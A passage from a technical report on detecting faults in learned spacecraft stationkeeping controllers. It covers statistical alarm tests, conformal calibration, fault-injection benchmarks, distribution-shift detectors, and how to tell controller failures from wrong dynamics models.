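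If the checks never stop, the cumulative index of a healthy flight will eventually fall below any fixed limit, even when the checks are correlated. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a result in probability theory. Dividing the permitted 5% by the number of planned checks keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 5% whatever the correlation, although it can be stricter than necessary.

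### Dilution

A cumulative index can also miss a sudden fault among many ordinary measurements. Suppose one measurement has a squared distance of 40, when the expected value is 6. The index for that measurement alone is about 5 in 10 million. If it follows 99 ordinary measurements, the total is 634, compared with an expected 600, and the cumulative index is still about 0.16.

The effect gets stronger as the flight goes on. The next table shows how large an error in one position component must be to lower the cumulative index to 0.00017. It assumes that sensor noise of 5 km is the only source of spread and that all the other numbers are typical.

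| Ordinary measurements so far | Squared distance needed | Error needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 23 km |
| 9 | 53 | 35 km |
| 99 | 138 | 58 km |
| 299 | 229 | 75 km |

Instability partly compensates for this. An uncorrected unstable error grows about 2.4-fold per manoeuvre cycle, so its contribution to the squared distance grows nearly sixfold. If the expectation model describes normal stationkeeping, an error that the cumulative index misses will probably trigger an alarm one cycle later. But that delay is more than a quarter of the 79 days an uncorrected 100 km error takes to reach the training cut-off. A sensor error that does not grow could go undetected for much longer.

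### Moving windows and sequential tests

**Moving windows.** The simplest remedy for dilution is to add up only the last $W$ NIS values and compare the sum with a chi-square distribution with $6W$ degrees of freedom. The choice of $W$ trades detection accuracy against delay. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured this trade-off for a detector of faults in learned controllers. Averaging the detector's score over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but also raised the average delay before an alarm from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a faulty run is higher than one from a clean run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

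**Likelihood ratios.** A sequential likelihood-ratio test compares the normal model with a model of a specific fault, much like Laskey's straw model, and updates the comparison after every measurement. Suppose the fault is a sensor whose noise variance is 1.5 times the assumed value. If $\epsilon_k$ is the NIS of measurement $k$, the logarithm of the ratio after $N$ measurements is

$$\ln \Lambda_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\epsilon_k}{6} - 3\ln 1.5\right).$$

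The term in brackets averages −0.22 when the sensor is healthy and +0.28 when it has the fault. If the normal model is correct, the chance that $\Lambda_N$ ever exceeds 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many checks the monitor makes. If the fault is present from the start, $\ln\Lambda_N$ reaches $\ln 20 \approx 3$ after about 11 measurements. The test is slow if the fault begins later, because a hundred healthy measurements lower $\ln\Lambda_N$ to about −22, and the faulty ones must first bring it back up to zero.

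**Cumulative sums.** The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, avoids the deficit by never letting the sum fall below zero. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write it as

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k),$$

where $e_t$ is the monitored quantity, $\nu$ its normal mean and $k$ a margin that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. For the noisy sensor, the likelihood ratio supplies the margin:

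$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \frac{\epsilon_t - 7.3}{6}\right).$$

If the monitor raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds $h$, the chance of a false alarm in $N$ measurements is at most $Ne^{-h}$. Setting $h$ to 8.7 keeps this chance to at most 5% over 300 measurements.

The table compares these tests when the noisy-sensor fault starts after 100 healthy measurements. Every limit keeps the chance of a false alarm in 300 measurements to about 5% or less. The delays are rough estimates based on average behaviour.

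| Test | Alarm when | Must be specified, besides the normal model | Delay in measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each measurement alone | NIS exceeds 26.6 | Nothing | 140 |
| Last 20 measurements | Sum exceeds 184 | Window length | 20 |
| All since the start | Index falls below 0.00017 | Nothing | 55 |
| Likelihood ratio since the start | Ratio exceeds 20 | Type and size of fault | 85 |
| CUSUM | $g_t$ exceeds 8.7 | Type and size of fault | 30 |

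The ranking changes for a single measurement with a squared distance of 40, which triggers only the single-measurement test. Two such measurements in a row would also trigger the CUSUM. The window detects the noisy sensor fastest partly because its length of 20 measurements suits a fault of this size and partly because the CUSUM's limit comes from a conservative bound. Simulation would probably justify a lower limit, which would shorten the CUSUM's delay. A sensible monitor would run the single-measurement test alongside a CUSUM or a window and allot half of the permitted false-alarm probability to each.

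Even 20 measurements can take a long time to collect. With one measurement per manoeuvre and 15 manoeuvres per revolution, they take 240 days. With 100 measurements per revolution, they take 36 days, but the alarm limits then have to allow for more checks.

### Conformal calibration

All these limits depend on the expectation model. If the dynamics are nonlinear or the noise is not Gaussian, the true false-alarm rate can be very different from the calculated one. Conformal calibration instead sets the limit from flights that went well. The engineer simulates $n$ successful flights, records the highest anomaly score in each and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. For a permitted false-alarm chance of $\alpha$, the limit is the maximum at rank

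$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 flights and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 96th. For the surprise index, where low values are the suspicious ones, the engineer records the minimum of each flight and uses the fifth lowest.

The method solves the problem of repeated checks because it counts whole flights. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that, for a monitor with a running score, the guarantee covers a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. It holds for any distribution of scores and any correlation between them over time.

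The rounding matters when there are few flights. With 20 flights and $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives the 19th-smallest maximum, and the chance that a new successful flight exceeds it is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The plain 90th percentile is the 18th-smallest, for which the chance is 14%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

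If healthy scores change over time, a single limit may work poorly in some phases of a task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) both use conformal limits that vary over the run. In the latter, the limit at each time is the average healthy score plus a margin, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is still at most $\alpha$. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also tested a simpler rule with a separate Gaussian limit for each time step. This rule was more sensitive but raised more false alarms, as expected, because it does not account for repeated checks.

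The guarantee requires the calibration flights and the real flight to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A real flight is not exchangeable with simulated ones if the simulator has the wrong sunlight pressure or omits momentum unloads. The guarantee also does not limit missed detections, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

The length of the calibration flights also matters. A limit with a 5% chance of a false alarm per revolution has a 64% chance of at least one over ten years, or 20 revolutions, if the revolutions are independent. Keeping the ten-year chance to 5% requires about 0.26% per revolution, for which the formula needs at least 390 simulated revolutions. Alternatively, the engineer could simulate whole ten-year flights and would need at least 19 for a 5% level.

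Adaptive conformal methods try to handle changed conditions by widening their prediction ranges after errors. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) uses this technique to forecast how far a system will stay from violating a safety requirement. It monitors the requirement rather than changes in conditions, because such changes do not always lead to failure. A spacecraft version would forecast the distance to the 100 km limit. However, the guarantee for adaptive methods applies to the average over a long series of predictions, and a spacecraft can leave its orbit before there are enough errors to learn from.

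### A fault-injection test

The calculations so far assume known faults and idealised noise. Engineers need to inject faults into simulated flights to find out how well a monitor detects realistic failures. Mittag and colleagues' benchmark injects nine kinds of sensor, actuator and dynamics fault. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds changes in the starting state, the reward and the way software runs a trained policy. For the halo orbit, a test might include the following.

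| Part | Faults to inject | Requirement for a realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Thruster | Missed manoeuvre, 20% too little thrust, repeat of the previous manoeuvre | The monitor receives the command, not the thrust delivered |
| Sensor | Extra noise, constant offset, delayed or missing reading | The policy acts on the faulty reading too |
| Policy | Wrong date, starting error outside the training range, corrupted weights | The thrusters carry out the bad command correctly |

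The requirement to simulate sensor faults live differs from the benchmark's procedure. Mittag and colleagues add most sensor faults to recordings of completed runs, so the faults do not affect the controller's actions. On a spacecraft where the policy and the monitor share a sensor, a false reading leads to a wrong manoeuvre, which changes the real trajectory. Only a live simulation includes this effect on the trajectory.

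**Severity.** Engineers should choose the size of each fault before seeing any detector's results, because otherwise they may pick faults that their detector happens to find. In the study of six simulated tasks, Mittag and colleagues first measured how much each fault changed the runs and selected five levels on that basis alone. They excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and task, for example because a stronger setting sometimes had a smaller effect. Severity has a large effect on detection. In the earlier benchmark, a detector that predicts the next state had an AUROC of 0.61 when a fault increased every change of state by 15%, and 0.93 when the increase was 120%.

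Each faulty flight needs a matching clean flight, with the same random numbers but no fault, and the analysis should compare the two at the same time in the flight. Otherwise, a score that always rises towards the end of a run can appear to detect the fault. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* had an AUROC of 0.90 when the comparison was with earlier parts of the same run, but only 0.54 when it was with matching clean runs. The surprise index can also mislead when the model omits process noise, because it would drop even without a fault, and a late fault would appear to cause the drop.

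Flights used to set the threshold should not be reused to measure the false-alarm rate. Mittag and colleagues used 30 clean runs per policy to fit the detectors, 20 to learn how scores normally change over time, 20 to set thresholds and another 20 for testing. They repeated this with ten independently trained policies for each task. Testing across policies matters for stationkeeping because a monitor that works with one trained network may fail with another.

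**Results to report.** The report of a test should include at least three results:

- False alarms, as the share of fault-free flights with at least one alarm and the number of separate alarms per year.
- Misses, as the share of flights that violated the requirement without an earlier alarm.
- Lead time, from the first alarm to the violation.

Lead time is meaningful only alongside the other two measures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which averages detection times over correctly flagged failures, warns that a detector can score well on this measure by raising an alarm immediately in every run. Harmless faults need their own category, because an alarm about a slightly weak thruster is correct as a report of a fault but false as a prediction that the spacecraft will leave its path.

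**A distance threshold as baseline.** The surprise index should have to beat a plain limit on the measured distance from the reference, set to give the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the requirement is 100 km and the baseline raises an alarm at 60 km. An uncorrected error along the unstable direction takes

$$180 \times \frac{\ln(100/60)}{\ln 1500} \approx 13 \text{ days}$$

to grow from one to the other. For this kind of failure the index is worth its complexity only if it gives more than 13 days' warning or misses fewer failures.

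### Detectors of distribution shift

Several recent studies test detectors of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. The broadest comparison for reinforcement learning, by Mittag and colleagues, uses six tasks, including a simple simulated Moon landing, walking robots and a video game. Its main results cover three sensor faults and a stuck actuator.

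The paper's own detector, ACTI, uses two neural networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and the commanded action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and the same action. ACTI compares how well the two predictions fit, measures how far the result is from its normal value at that time step, and averages this deviation over 20 steps. A simpler version, ACTI-Forward, uses only the first network.

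| Detector | What it checks | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Forward and backward predictions | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| ACTI-Forward | Forward prediction | about 0.960 | about 9 |
| PEDM | Forward predictions from several networks | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| Time-series features | Averages, spreads and changes in a window | 0.898 | 38.9 |
| Occupancy | Whether the pair of state and action is familiar | 0.862 | 59.9 |
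| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of the state from its overall average | 0.827 | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation of each state component | 0.740 | 182.5 |

The difference in AUROC between the first two rows is not statistically significant, but ACTI-Forward was reliably faster, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. This is encouraging for NIS tests because ACTI-Forward scores each new state by its improbability given the previous state and the command, so it resembles a moving window of NIS values with learned dynamics. The study's CUSUM performed poorly, but it accumulated deviations of the raw state from a fixed average, and the state changes a great deal in a healthy run. The version described above accumulates NIS values, which measure prediction errors, so the poor result does not count against it.

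Two features of the study limit its usefulness to a spacecraft operator. Its thresholds allowed false alarms at about 5% of clean steps, or about 25 steps in a run of 500. Lowering that rate to 0.00017 per step would lengthen the detection delays. The study also included no policy faults, so it could not have exposed detectors that accept a bad command without checking it. It gave little opportunity to measure the value of the occupancy detector, which could detect that a policy had entered unfamiliar states.

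A high AUROC does not guarantee a timely alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* compared eight detectors on a single Moon-landing policy. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score from clean runs, and scores in faulty runs often stayed below it until late. The time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps.

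Some effective detectors are very simple. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics, the average over an episode and a measure of the episode's similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or beat more elaborate detectors on standard tests. Its accuracy was on average about 5 percentage points higher than that of strong baselines, and it used roughly 600 times less computation. For stationkeeping, the average offset over a revolution would be a natural first statistic to try.

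### Inspecting the policy

A monitor of the policy's inputs can raise an alarm before the thrusters fire, while a trajectory check can detect a bad decision only after the spacecraft has moved. The monitor can also check inputs that are not measurements of the trajectory, such as the count of remaining manoeuvres that Bonasera and colleagues reset each time in their ten-year simulation. If a software fault stopped the reset, a simple check on the range of each input would find it at once, but position and velocity measurements would not show it until a manoeuvre had gone wrong.

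Other detectors use the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes between input and action. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied OpenVLA, a large network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. They fitted linear classifiers, or probes, to recognise activations from the last steps before a failure. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method that measured how much the robot's actions changed when the image shifted slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

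The probe was much weaker in other conditions, and its AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image jittered. It also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per clean episode, although its threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from those same clean runs. The fitting and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed, so even the figure of 0.972 may be optimistic. Mahato and Ren do not claim that the probe is ready for use, and they call for tests with independent starting positions and seeds.

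A stationkeeping network is far smaller, with 48 hidden units in the one used by Bonasera and colleagues, so recording every activation would be easy. The inputs and weights fully determine the activations in a network of this type, so a probe cannot add information about the spacecraft's surroundings, although it may summarise the inputs in a more useful form. Before a manoeuvre, however, activations can reveal that radiation has corrupted a weight in memory, which neither the inputs nor the trajectory can show. The activations will differ from those of a protected copy of the network that receives the same inputs.

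Another source of evidence is the critic, a second network that many reinforcement-learning methods train to estimate the future reward of an action. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, obtains several estimates from the critic of a controller for an electricity network. Large disagreement among them suggests that the state and action are unlike those in training. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over. This check could flag an unfamiliar manoeuvre before the spacecraft carries it out, but the estimates can agree and still be wrong.

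Checks on the policy can miss a thruster that delivers too little thrust, because the policy's inputs, activations and critic can all look normal until the spacecraft has drifted into an unfamiliar state. A trajectory check that receives the commands can detect the weak response earlier.

An engineer who uses both an input check and a trajectory check has to decide how to combine them. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* raises an alarm only when a score based on observations and a score based on actions are both above their limits. It detected 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a variant that detected all of them. The same rule would be risky for a spacecraft, because a weak thruster may at first affect only the trajectory check, and a wrong date may at first affect only the input check. If either check could raise an alarm alone, with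 each allowed half the permitted false-alarm rate, the monitor could still detect both faults.

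## Telling a failing controller from a wrong model of the dynamics

An alarm means only that the measurements and the expectation model disagree. The policy may have commanded a bad manoeuvre, the model may have the wrong value for sunlight pressure, or the sensor may be noisier than its specification. Conlon and colleagues describe their surprise check as a way of monitoring the quality of the agent's model given the task. An operator who misidentifies the cause of an alarm may switch off a good controller or keep a bad one running.

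### What each cause looks like

The table gives an invented example of each likely cause. It assumes the 21.67-day manoeuvre cycle and burns of 13 mm/s, the average in the ten-year flight that Bonasera and colleagues simulated. The distances exclude error growth during the cycle.

| Cause | Example | Displacement after one cycle | Pattern over several cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified gravity | Moon missing from the model | Depends on the Moon's position | Smooth, repeats with the month and the year |
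| Sunlight pressure | 10% stronger than modelled | 18 km | Always away from the Sun |
| Thruster misfire | One burn does not happen | 24 km | Starts at a single burn |
| Thruster bias | 20% too little thrust | 5 km | Opposite to every burn, larger after large burns |
| Wrong sensor noise | Variance 1.5 times the assumed value | None | Scatter with no lasting direction |
| Navigation error | Position estimate 10 km off | Depends on the policy's response | Persists, or returns at the same point in the orbit |
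| Poor policy action | Burn twice as large as needed | 24 km | Follows an unusual command, in the commanded direction |

The sunlight figure is based on an unmodelled acceleration of $10^{-8}$ m/s², about a tenth of the push from sunlight on a spacecraft with 20 m² of area per tonne. This acceleration moves the spacecraft by $\tfrac12 at^2 \approx 18$ km in one cycle. A missed burn has a similar effect, so one cycle of data may not be enough to tell the two apart. Data from later cycles can distinguish them, because the sunlight keeps pushing in the same direction.

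Errors in gravity models are common in this field. *OrbitZoo* notes that researchers have frequently trained controllers in the circular restricted three-body problem (CR3BP), which often fails to capture real dynamics. If the expectation model uses the same equations as the training simulator, the policy may perform badly around the real Moon, and the model will not predict it.

Burn errors need a model of their own because they scale with the burn. Shrivastava and Oguri write the executed manoeuvre as

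$$u_{\text{executed}} = u + \epsilon_p\,(w \times u) + \epsilon_m\,w_4\,u,$$

where $\epsilon_p$ sets the pointing error, $\epsilon_m$ sets the error in size, and the vector $w$ and the number $w_4$ are random. They call it an oversimplification to add the same noise to every burn. With a 5% error in size, a 13 mm/s burn leaves the spacecraft about 1 km off after a cycle, while a 0.14 m/s burn leaves it 13 km off. A monitor that expects the same noise after both will raise false alarms after large corrections.

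In *Reinforcement Learning for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design of Interplanetary Missions*, Zavoli and Federici (2020) used that 5% figure and pointing errors of one degree about each axis to train a policy for a flight to Mars. They point out that the resulting thrust is not Gaussian even though each error is.

A navigation filter's accuracy may depend on where in the orbit the spacecraft takes its measurements, as it did in *Autonomous Navigation and Station-Keeping on Near-Rectilinear Halo Orbits*, so navigation errors can vary around the orbit. Surprise that recurs at the same point in each revolution is therefore a reason to check the navigation geometry as well as the gravity model.

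All these traces fade as the unstable mode comes to dominate the error. If an error starts with equal components along the unstable mode and a neutral one, the unstable component is about 14 times the neutral one after three cycles. By then, a thruster fault and a gravity error can look almost the same. The first few measurements after onset contain most of the evidence about the cause, so the spacecraft should store them in full detail.

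### What extra process noise costs

When a model raises too many false alarms, engineers often add process noise to widen the predicted spread. But a wider spread also makes real faults look more normal.

Consider a check on one measurement with six components, at an alarm level of 0.05. The limit on the squared distance is then 12.59. The noncentrality of a fault is the squared size of the average shift $m$ that it causes, scaled by the covariance:

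$$\lambda = m^T\Sigma^{-1}m.$$

A shift of about 4.5 standard deviations in one component gives $\lambda = 20$, and the check detects it about 94% of the time. If the engineer doubles the assumed covariance, every squared distance halves. The table compares the case where the original covariance was right with the case where the real disturbances have twice the assumed variance.

| Real variance | Assumed variance | False alarms | Detection of the same fault |
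|---|---|---|---|
| As first modelled | As first modelled | 5% | 94% |
| As first modelled | Doubled | 0.03% | 49% |
| Doubled | As first modelled | 39% | 94% |
| Doubled | Doubled | 5% | 64% |

In the second row, the engineer gives up almost half the detections to remove false alarms, even though their rate was already as intended. In the fourth row, the extra noise is justified, but detection is still lower than at first because the fault is smaller relative to the real disturbances. No alarm limit can restore the original combination of 5% false alarms and 94% detection.

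Doubling the whole covariance has the same effect as doubling the alarm limit. Process noise usually widens the covariance more in some directions than in others, so an engineer can choose where to lose sensitivity. Suppose an engineer doubts the model of sunlight pressure and doubles the variance only along the line to the Sun. The detection rate for the same fault falls to about two-thirds if the shift lies along that line, but hardly changes if the shift is perpendicular to it.

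A monitor with an upper limit on the surprise index would also detect a model that assumes too much noise. With a doubled covariance, ten healthy measurements have an average squared distance of 30, but the model predicts 60. The index is then above 0.999.

Process noise is a poor description of a steady push because it assumes an independent disturbance in each cycle, while the sunlight error always has the same sign. Assuming noise of 18 km per cycle would prevent individual checks from raising alarms, but after 20 cycles the average unexplained displacement would still be about three standard errors from zero. A monitor that keeps this running average can show the engineer that the mean needs correcting.

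### When Gaussian propagation fails

Strong nonlinearity can bend the cloud of possible states into a curve. An ellipsoid around the curved cloud includes empty space inside the bend and may exclude the tips. The monitor can then accept a nearly impossible measurement and reject an ordinary one.

*Comparison of uncertainty propagation techniques in small-body environment* (2024) compared methods for predicting the spread of possible spacecraft states near an asteroid. Linear propagation underestimated the spread, which would cause false alarms in a monitor. The sigma-point method tended to overestimate it, which would cause missed detections. Polynomial chaos, which represents the final state as a polynomial in the random inputs, kept the relative error of the standard deviation below 1%.

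In halo orbits that pass close to the Moon, the uncertainty in a spacecraft's state departs from a Gaussian mainly near the closest point. Gupta and DeMars (2026), in *Cislunar State and Uncertainty Propagation via the Modified Generalized Equinoctial Orbital Elements*, simulated 10,000 spacecraft on the orbit planned for the Gateway station, with initial standard deviations of 1 km in position and 1 cm/s in velocity. They applied the Henze-Zirkler test, which compares the distances among the samples with those a Gaussian would produce. In ordinary position and velocity coordinates, the test rejected a Gaussian when the spacecraft passed the Moon after about 3.25 days. In orbital elements that build the main gravitational forces into the coordinates, it did not reject a Gaussian at any time in the 6.5-day revolution.

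A better choice of coordinates may therefore take less computation than a more complicated distribution. In some orbits, however, it only delays the problem. On an elongated orbit around the Moon, for example, the new coordinates kept the cloud Gaussian for about a day.

With 10,000 samples, the test can also reject a Gaussian because of a departure too small to matter to a monitor. *Unscented and Higher-Order Linear Covariance Fidelity Checks and Measures of Non-Gaussianity* (Kulik, Hastings and LeGrand, 2025) uses a measure that is easier to relate to alarms. This is the average squared distance of the true states under the linear prediction, which should be 6 for six components. On a similar lunar orbit, it stayed below 7 except from about day 2.6 to day 3.9, around the closest approach. If the error is the same in all directions, even an average of 7 raises the false-alarm rate at the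 0.05 level to about 9.5%.

Orbit-determination specialists use tests of "uncertainty realism" to check the whole distribution of these distances. *Near-Linear Orbit Uncertainty Propagation in the Perturbed Two-Body Problem* (2022) follows this procedure:

1. Propagate the mean and the covariance to the time of interest.
2. Draw random starting states from the initial covariance and propagate each one with the full dynamics.
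3. Calculate each final state's squared distance from the mean, using the propagated covariance.
4. Compare the distribution of these distances with a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom.

The last step uses the Cramér-von Mises test, which sums the squared gaps between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. This procedure suits a surprise-index monitor better than the Henze-Zirkler test, which scales the samples by their own covariance and so can pass a Gaussian cloud twice as wide as predicted. Both tests assume the simulator is correct, so neither can detect a force that the simulator lacks.

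None of these results are for a Sun-Earth L2 halo orbit. The Gaussian approximation probably holds for longer there, because the orbit has no comparable close pass and regular manoeuvres keep errors small. The approximation is least reliable when the spacecraft has drifted from the orbit for a long time without correction, or when the initial uncertainty is very large.

A Gaussian mixture can follow a curved cloud by covering it with several small ellipsoids. *Physics-informed Learning for Orbital Uncertainty Propagation with Error Bounds* (2026) uses mixtures of 10 to 40 components as a baseline and propagates each component linearly. Forty components take roughly 40 times as much computation as one. Shrivastava and Oguri point out that thruster outages can make the number of components grow exponentially with the number of burns, because each burn may or may not happen. Fifteen burns have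 $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible histories.

A mixture also has no chi-square formula for the surprise index. The monitor has to draw samples from the mixture, calculate the probability density of each, and find the share with a lower density than the actual measurement. Estimating an index near 0.05 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 1,900 samples. At 0.00017, the level for 300 checks in ten years, it takes about 590,000. That many samples would be a heavy load for a flight computer, but the spacecraft could run the Gaussian check on board, and computers on the ground could do the sampling after an alarm.

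### A diagnosis procedure

The first step is to compare the commanded velocity change with the one the spacecraft achieved, preferably using measurements from just before and after the burn. If each velocity measurement has an error of 1 mm/s, the difference has an error of 1.4 mm/s. A missed burn of 13 mm/s would then stand out by nine standard deviations, but a 20% shortfall would amount to only 1.8. Over ten such burns, which take seven months, the engineer can estimate the ratio of delivered to commanded thrust to within 3.4%, which is enough to detect the shortfall clearly.

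Next, the operator should run two checks in parallel. A path check compares the measurements with those expected if the spacecraft is flying near the reference, and a response check compares them with those the commands should have produced. If only the path check raises an alarm, the commands are the most likely cause.

The operator should then test the sensors separately. Conlon and colleagues calculate their index from only part of the state, because some parts matter more to the task than others. Splitting the state in the same way can show which sensor disagrees with the model. If two independent sensors measure the same position, the difference between their readings does not depend on the trajectory, so errors in the dynamics model do not affect it. With noise of 5 km in each sensor, a 10 km offset in one of them shifts the mean difference by about six standard errors after 20 comparisons.

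The last step is to compare several dynamical models, for instance one without the Moon, one with stronger sunlight pressure and one with a weak thruster. Each runs through the same measurements and commands, and the engineer ranks them by

$$\ln p = -\frac12\sum_k\left(\epsilon_k + \ln|S_k|\right) + \text{constant},$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the NIS of measurement $k$ and $S_k$ its predicted covariance. The second term prevents a model from winning just by predicting a wide spread. If the original covariance is right, doubling it lowers the average $\epsilon_k$ from 6 to 3 but adds $6\ln 2 = 4.2$, so the original model still wins.

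This comparison can be slow. If stronger sunlight adds 18 km per cycle and the prediction has a standard deviation of 19 km, the correct model takes about seven cycles, or five months, to become 20 times as probable as the old one. This assumes one measurement per cycle along one axis; more frequent tracking would shorten the time. The best model may still be wrong, so its surprise index needs checking too.

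| Path check | Response check | Burn check | Sensor check | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Poor policy action |
| Quiet at first | Alarm after burns | Alarm | Quiet | Thruster misfire or bias |
| Quiet | Alarm, regular pattern | Quiet | Quiet | Gravity or sunlight error that the policy corrects |
| Alarm | Alarm | Quiet | Quiet | Force too strong for the policy to correct, or two faults |
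| Usually quiet | Alarm, changing direction | Quiet | Alarm | Wrong sensor noise |
| Quiet or alarm | Alarm, steady direction | Quiet | Alarm | Sensor offset or navigation error |
| Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | No fault, or a model too loose to reveal one |

For the last row, propellant use can help to decide between the two explanations.

### Cases that remain ambiguous

With a single sensor, a constant offset can look exactly like a constant force. Suppose every reading along the unstable direction is too high by $b$, and the true offset grows by a factor $a$ per cycle. If $u_k$ is the effect of the manoeuvre by the end of the cycle, the readings follow

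$$y_{k+1} = a\,y_k + u_k - (a-1)\,b,$$

apart from noise. With $a = 2.4$ and $b = 10$ km, the last term is −14 km. A perfect sensor on a spacecraft with an unmodelled push of −14 km per cycle would produce the same sequence, so no statistical test on these readings alone can separate the two. A second sensor can, or measurements of other components that the force and the offset affect differently.

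A monitor that shares a sensor with the controller can miss that sensor's errors, as the attitude controller in *LeLaR* illustrates. The satellite had no accurate continuous measurement of its absolute orientation, so its pointing error was calculated by adding up readings from the same gyroscopes the controller used. A slow gyroscope drift could have turned the satellite without appearing in that error. This was acceptable for the experiment, which assessed only relative control performance, but it would be a serious flaw in a monitor.

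A weak thruster can also look like stronger sunlight. If the policy always burns towards the Sun to cancel the pressure of sunlight, both errors appear as an extra push away from the Sun. The monitor can tell them apart only when the size of the burns changes, because only the thruster error changes in proportion to burn size.

A poor command can come from a corrupted network or from a healthy network with a false input. Engineers can run a copy of the policy on the ground with the recorded input. If the copy gives a different command, the fault lies in the onboard software or hardware. If it gives the same command, they can rerun the copy with an independent position estimate. If the new command is normal, the recorded input was probably false, but if it is still poor, the problem is probably in the training.

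### Models that adapt in flight

An expectation model can learn from flight data, for example by updating its estimate of sunlight pressure after every cycle. This removes false alarms caused by a steady error without widening the spread. However, the model can also learn a slow failure as normal behavior.

Let $d_k$ be the unexplained displacement in cycle $k$. A simple adaptive model keeps a running estimate

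$$\hat d_{k+1} = \hat d_k + \eta\,(d_k - \hat d_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and adds it to its next prediction. Suppose a failing thruster increases the unexplained displacement by 1 km every cycle. The estimate lags behind by $1/\eta$ km, so with $\eta = 0.2$ the monitor never sees more than 5 km. Against a predicted standard deviation of 19 km, that is invisible in any single check. After 40 cycles the displacement has reached 40 km per cycle. With $\eta = 0.05$ the lag approaches 20 km, which a test over several cycles could detect.

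The discrepancy caused by a sudden fault is largest at first and shrinks toward zero with each update. If the displacement jumps by 60 km, the discrepancy is 60 km in the first cycle but only 16 km after six updates at $\eta = 0.2$. A monitor that does not raise an alarm early may therefore never raise one. If the controller also adapts to faults, the path check may miss the fault as well.

Several precautions reduce this risk. The monitor can stop learning as soon as a check looks suspicious, and it can run a fixed copy of the original model beside the adaptive one. It can also learn only quantities with known physical limits. For example, a surface cannot reflect more light than reaches it, so an estimate that implies it does points to another fault. The most useful precaution is to raise an alarm when the total learned correction exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 20 km, the monitor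 would report the failing thruster after about 25 cycles, even if no single measurement looked surprising.

A model can match flight data even if its fitted quantities are wrong. *OrbitZoo* adjusted the drag and reflection coefficients of simulated Starlink satellites until the simulator matched real trajectories with an average error of 0.16%. The coefficients may have compensated for other errors. A small percentage error can also be a large distance. For example, 0.16% of the distance to L2 is 2,400 km.

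### Learned controllers under unmodelled dynamics

Two recent demonstrations show that a learned controller can work in space after training in simulation. *LeLaR* trained its controller in a simulator that varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis. Before launch, the engineers found that speed estimates for the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, could be inaccurate below 350 revolutions per minute. They added magnetic actuators to the controller as a precaution, but in early orbital tests the part of the network that drives the wheels performed well enough alone. They also flew the satellite's conventional controller under the same conditions. This comparison helps with diagnosis because poor results from both controllers would suggest a problem with something they share.

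Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, 2025) trained a network in simulation to replace the standard motion control of Astrobee, a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station. They then used the network to control the robot on the station. This demonstration did not involve an unstable orbit.

The clearest evidence on faults comes from simulations in Tammam's doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control* (2025), which tested satellite rendezvous controllers with progressively worse actuators and sensors. The baseline controller's position error exceeded 45 m and reached as much as 1,000 m. A second controller, trained under varied conditions and with safety constraints, stayed within 5 m but approached its target more slowly. This robustness makes diagnosis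 harder, because a path check would show little wrong while the hardware deteriorated, although a response check could still detect the deterioration.

Conventional controllers can fail for the same reasons. In simulation, one of Tammam's learned controllers performed about as well as a standard feedback controller. On a hardware test rig with real sensors, actuators and delays, two learned controllers reduced the position error from about 110 m to below 5 m, but the standard controller could not stabilise the vehicle.

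Varied training helps only if it covers the right variations. *Mitigating Data Scarcity in Spaceflight Applications for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the usual methods for closing the gap between simulators and reality depend on the quality, diversity and quantity of the training data. It lists friction, drag, actuator delays and structural flexibility among the effects a model may omit.

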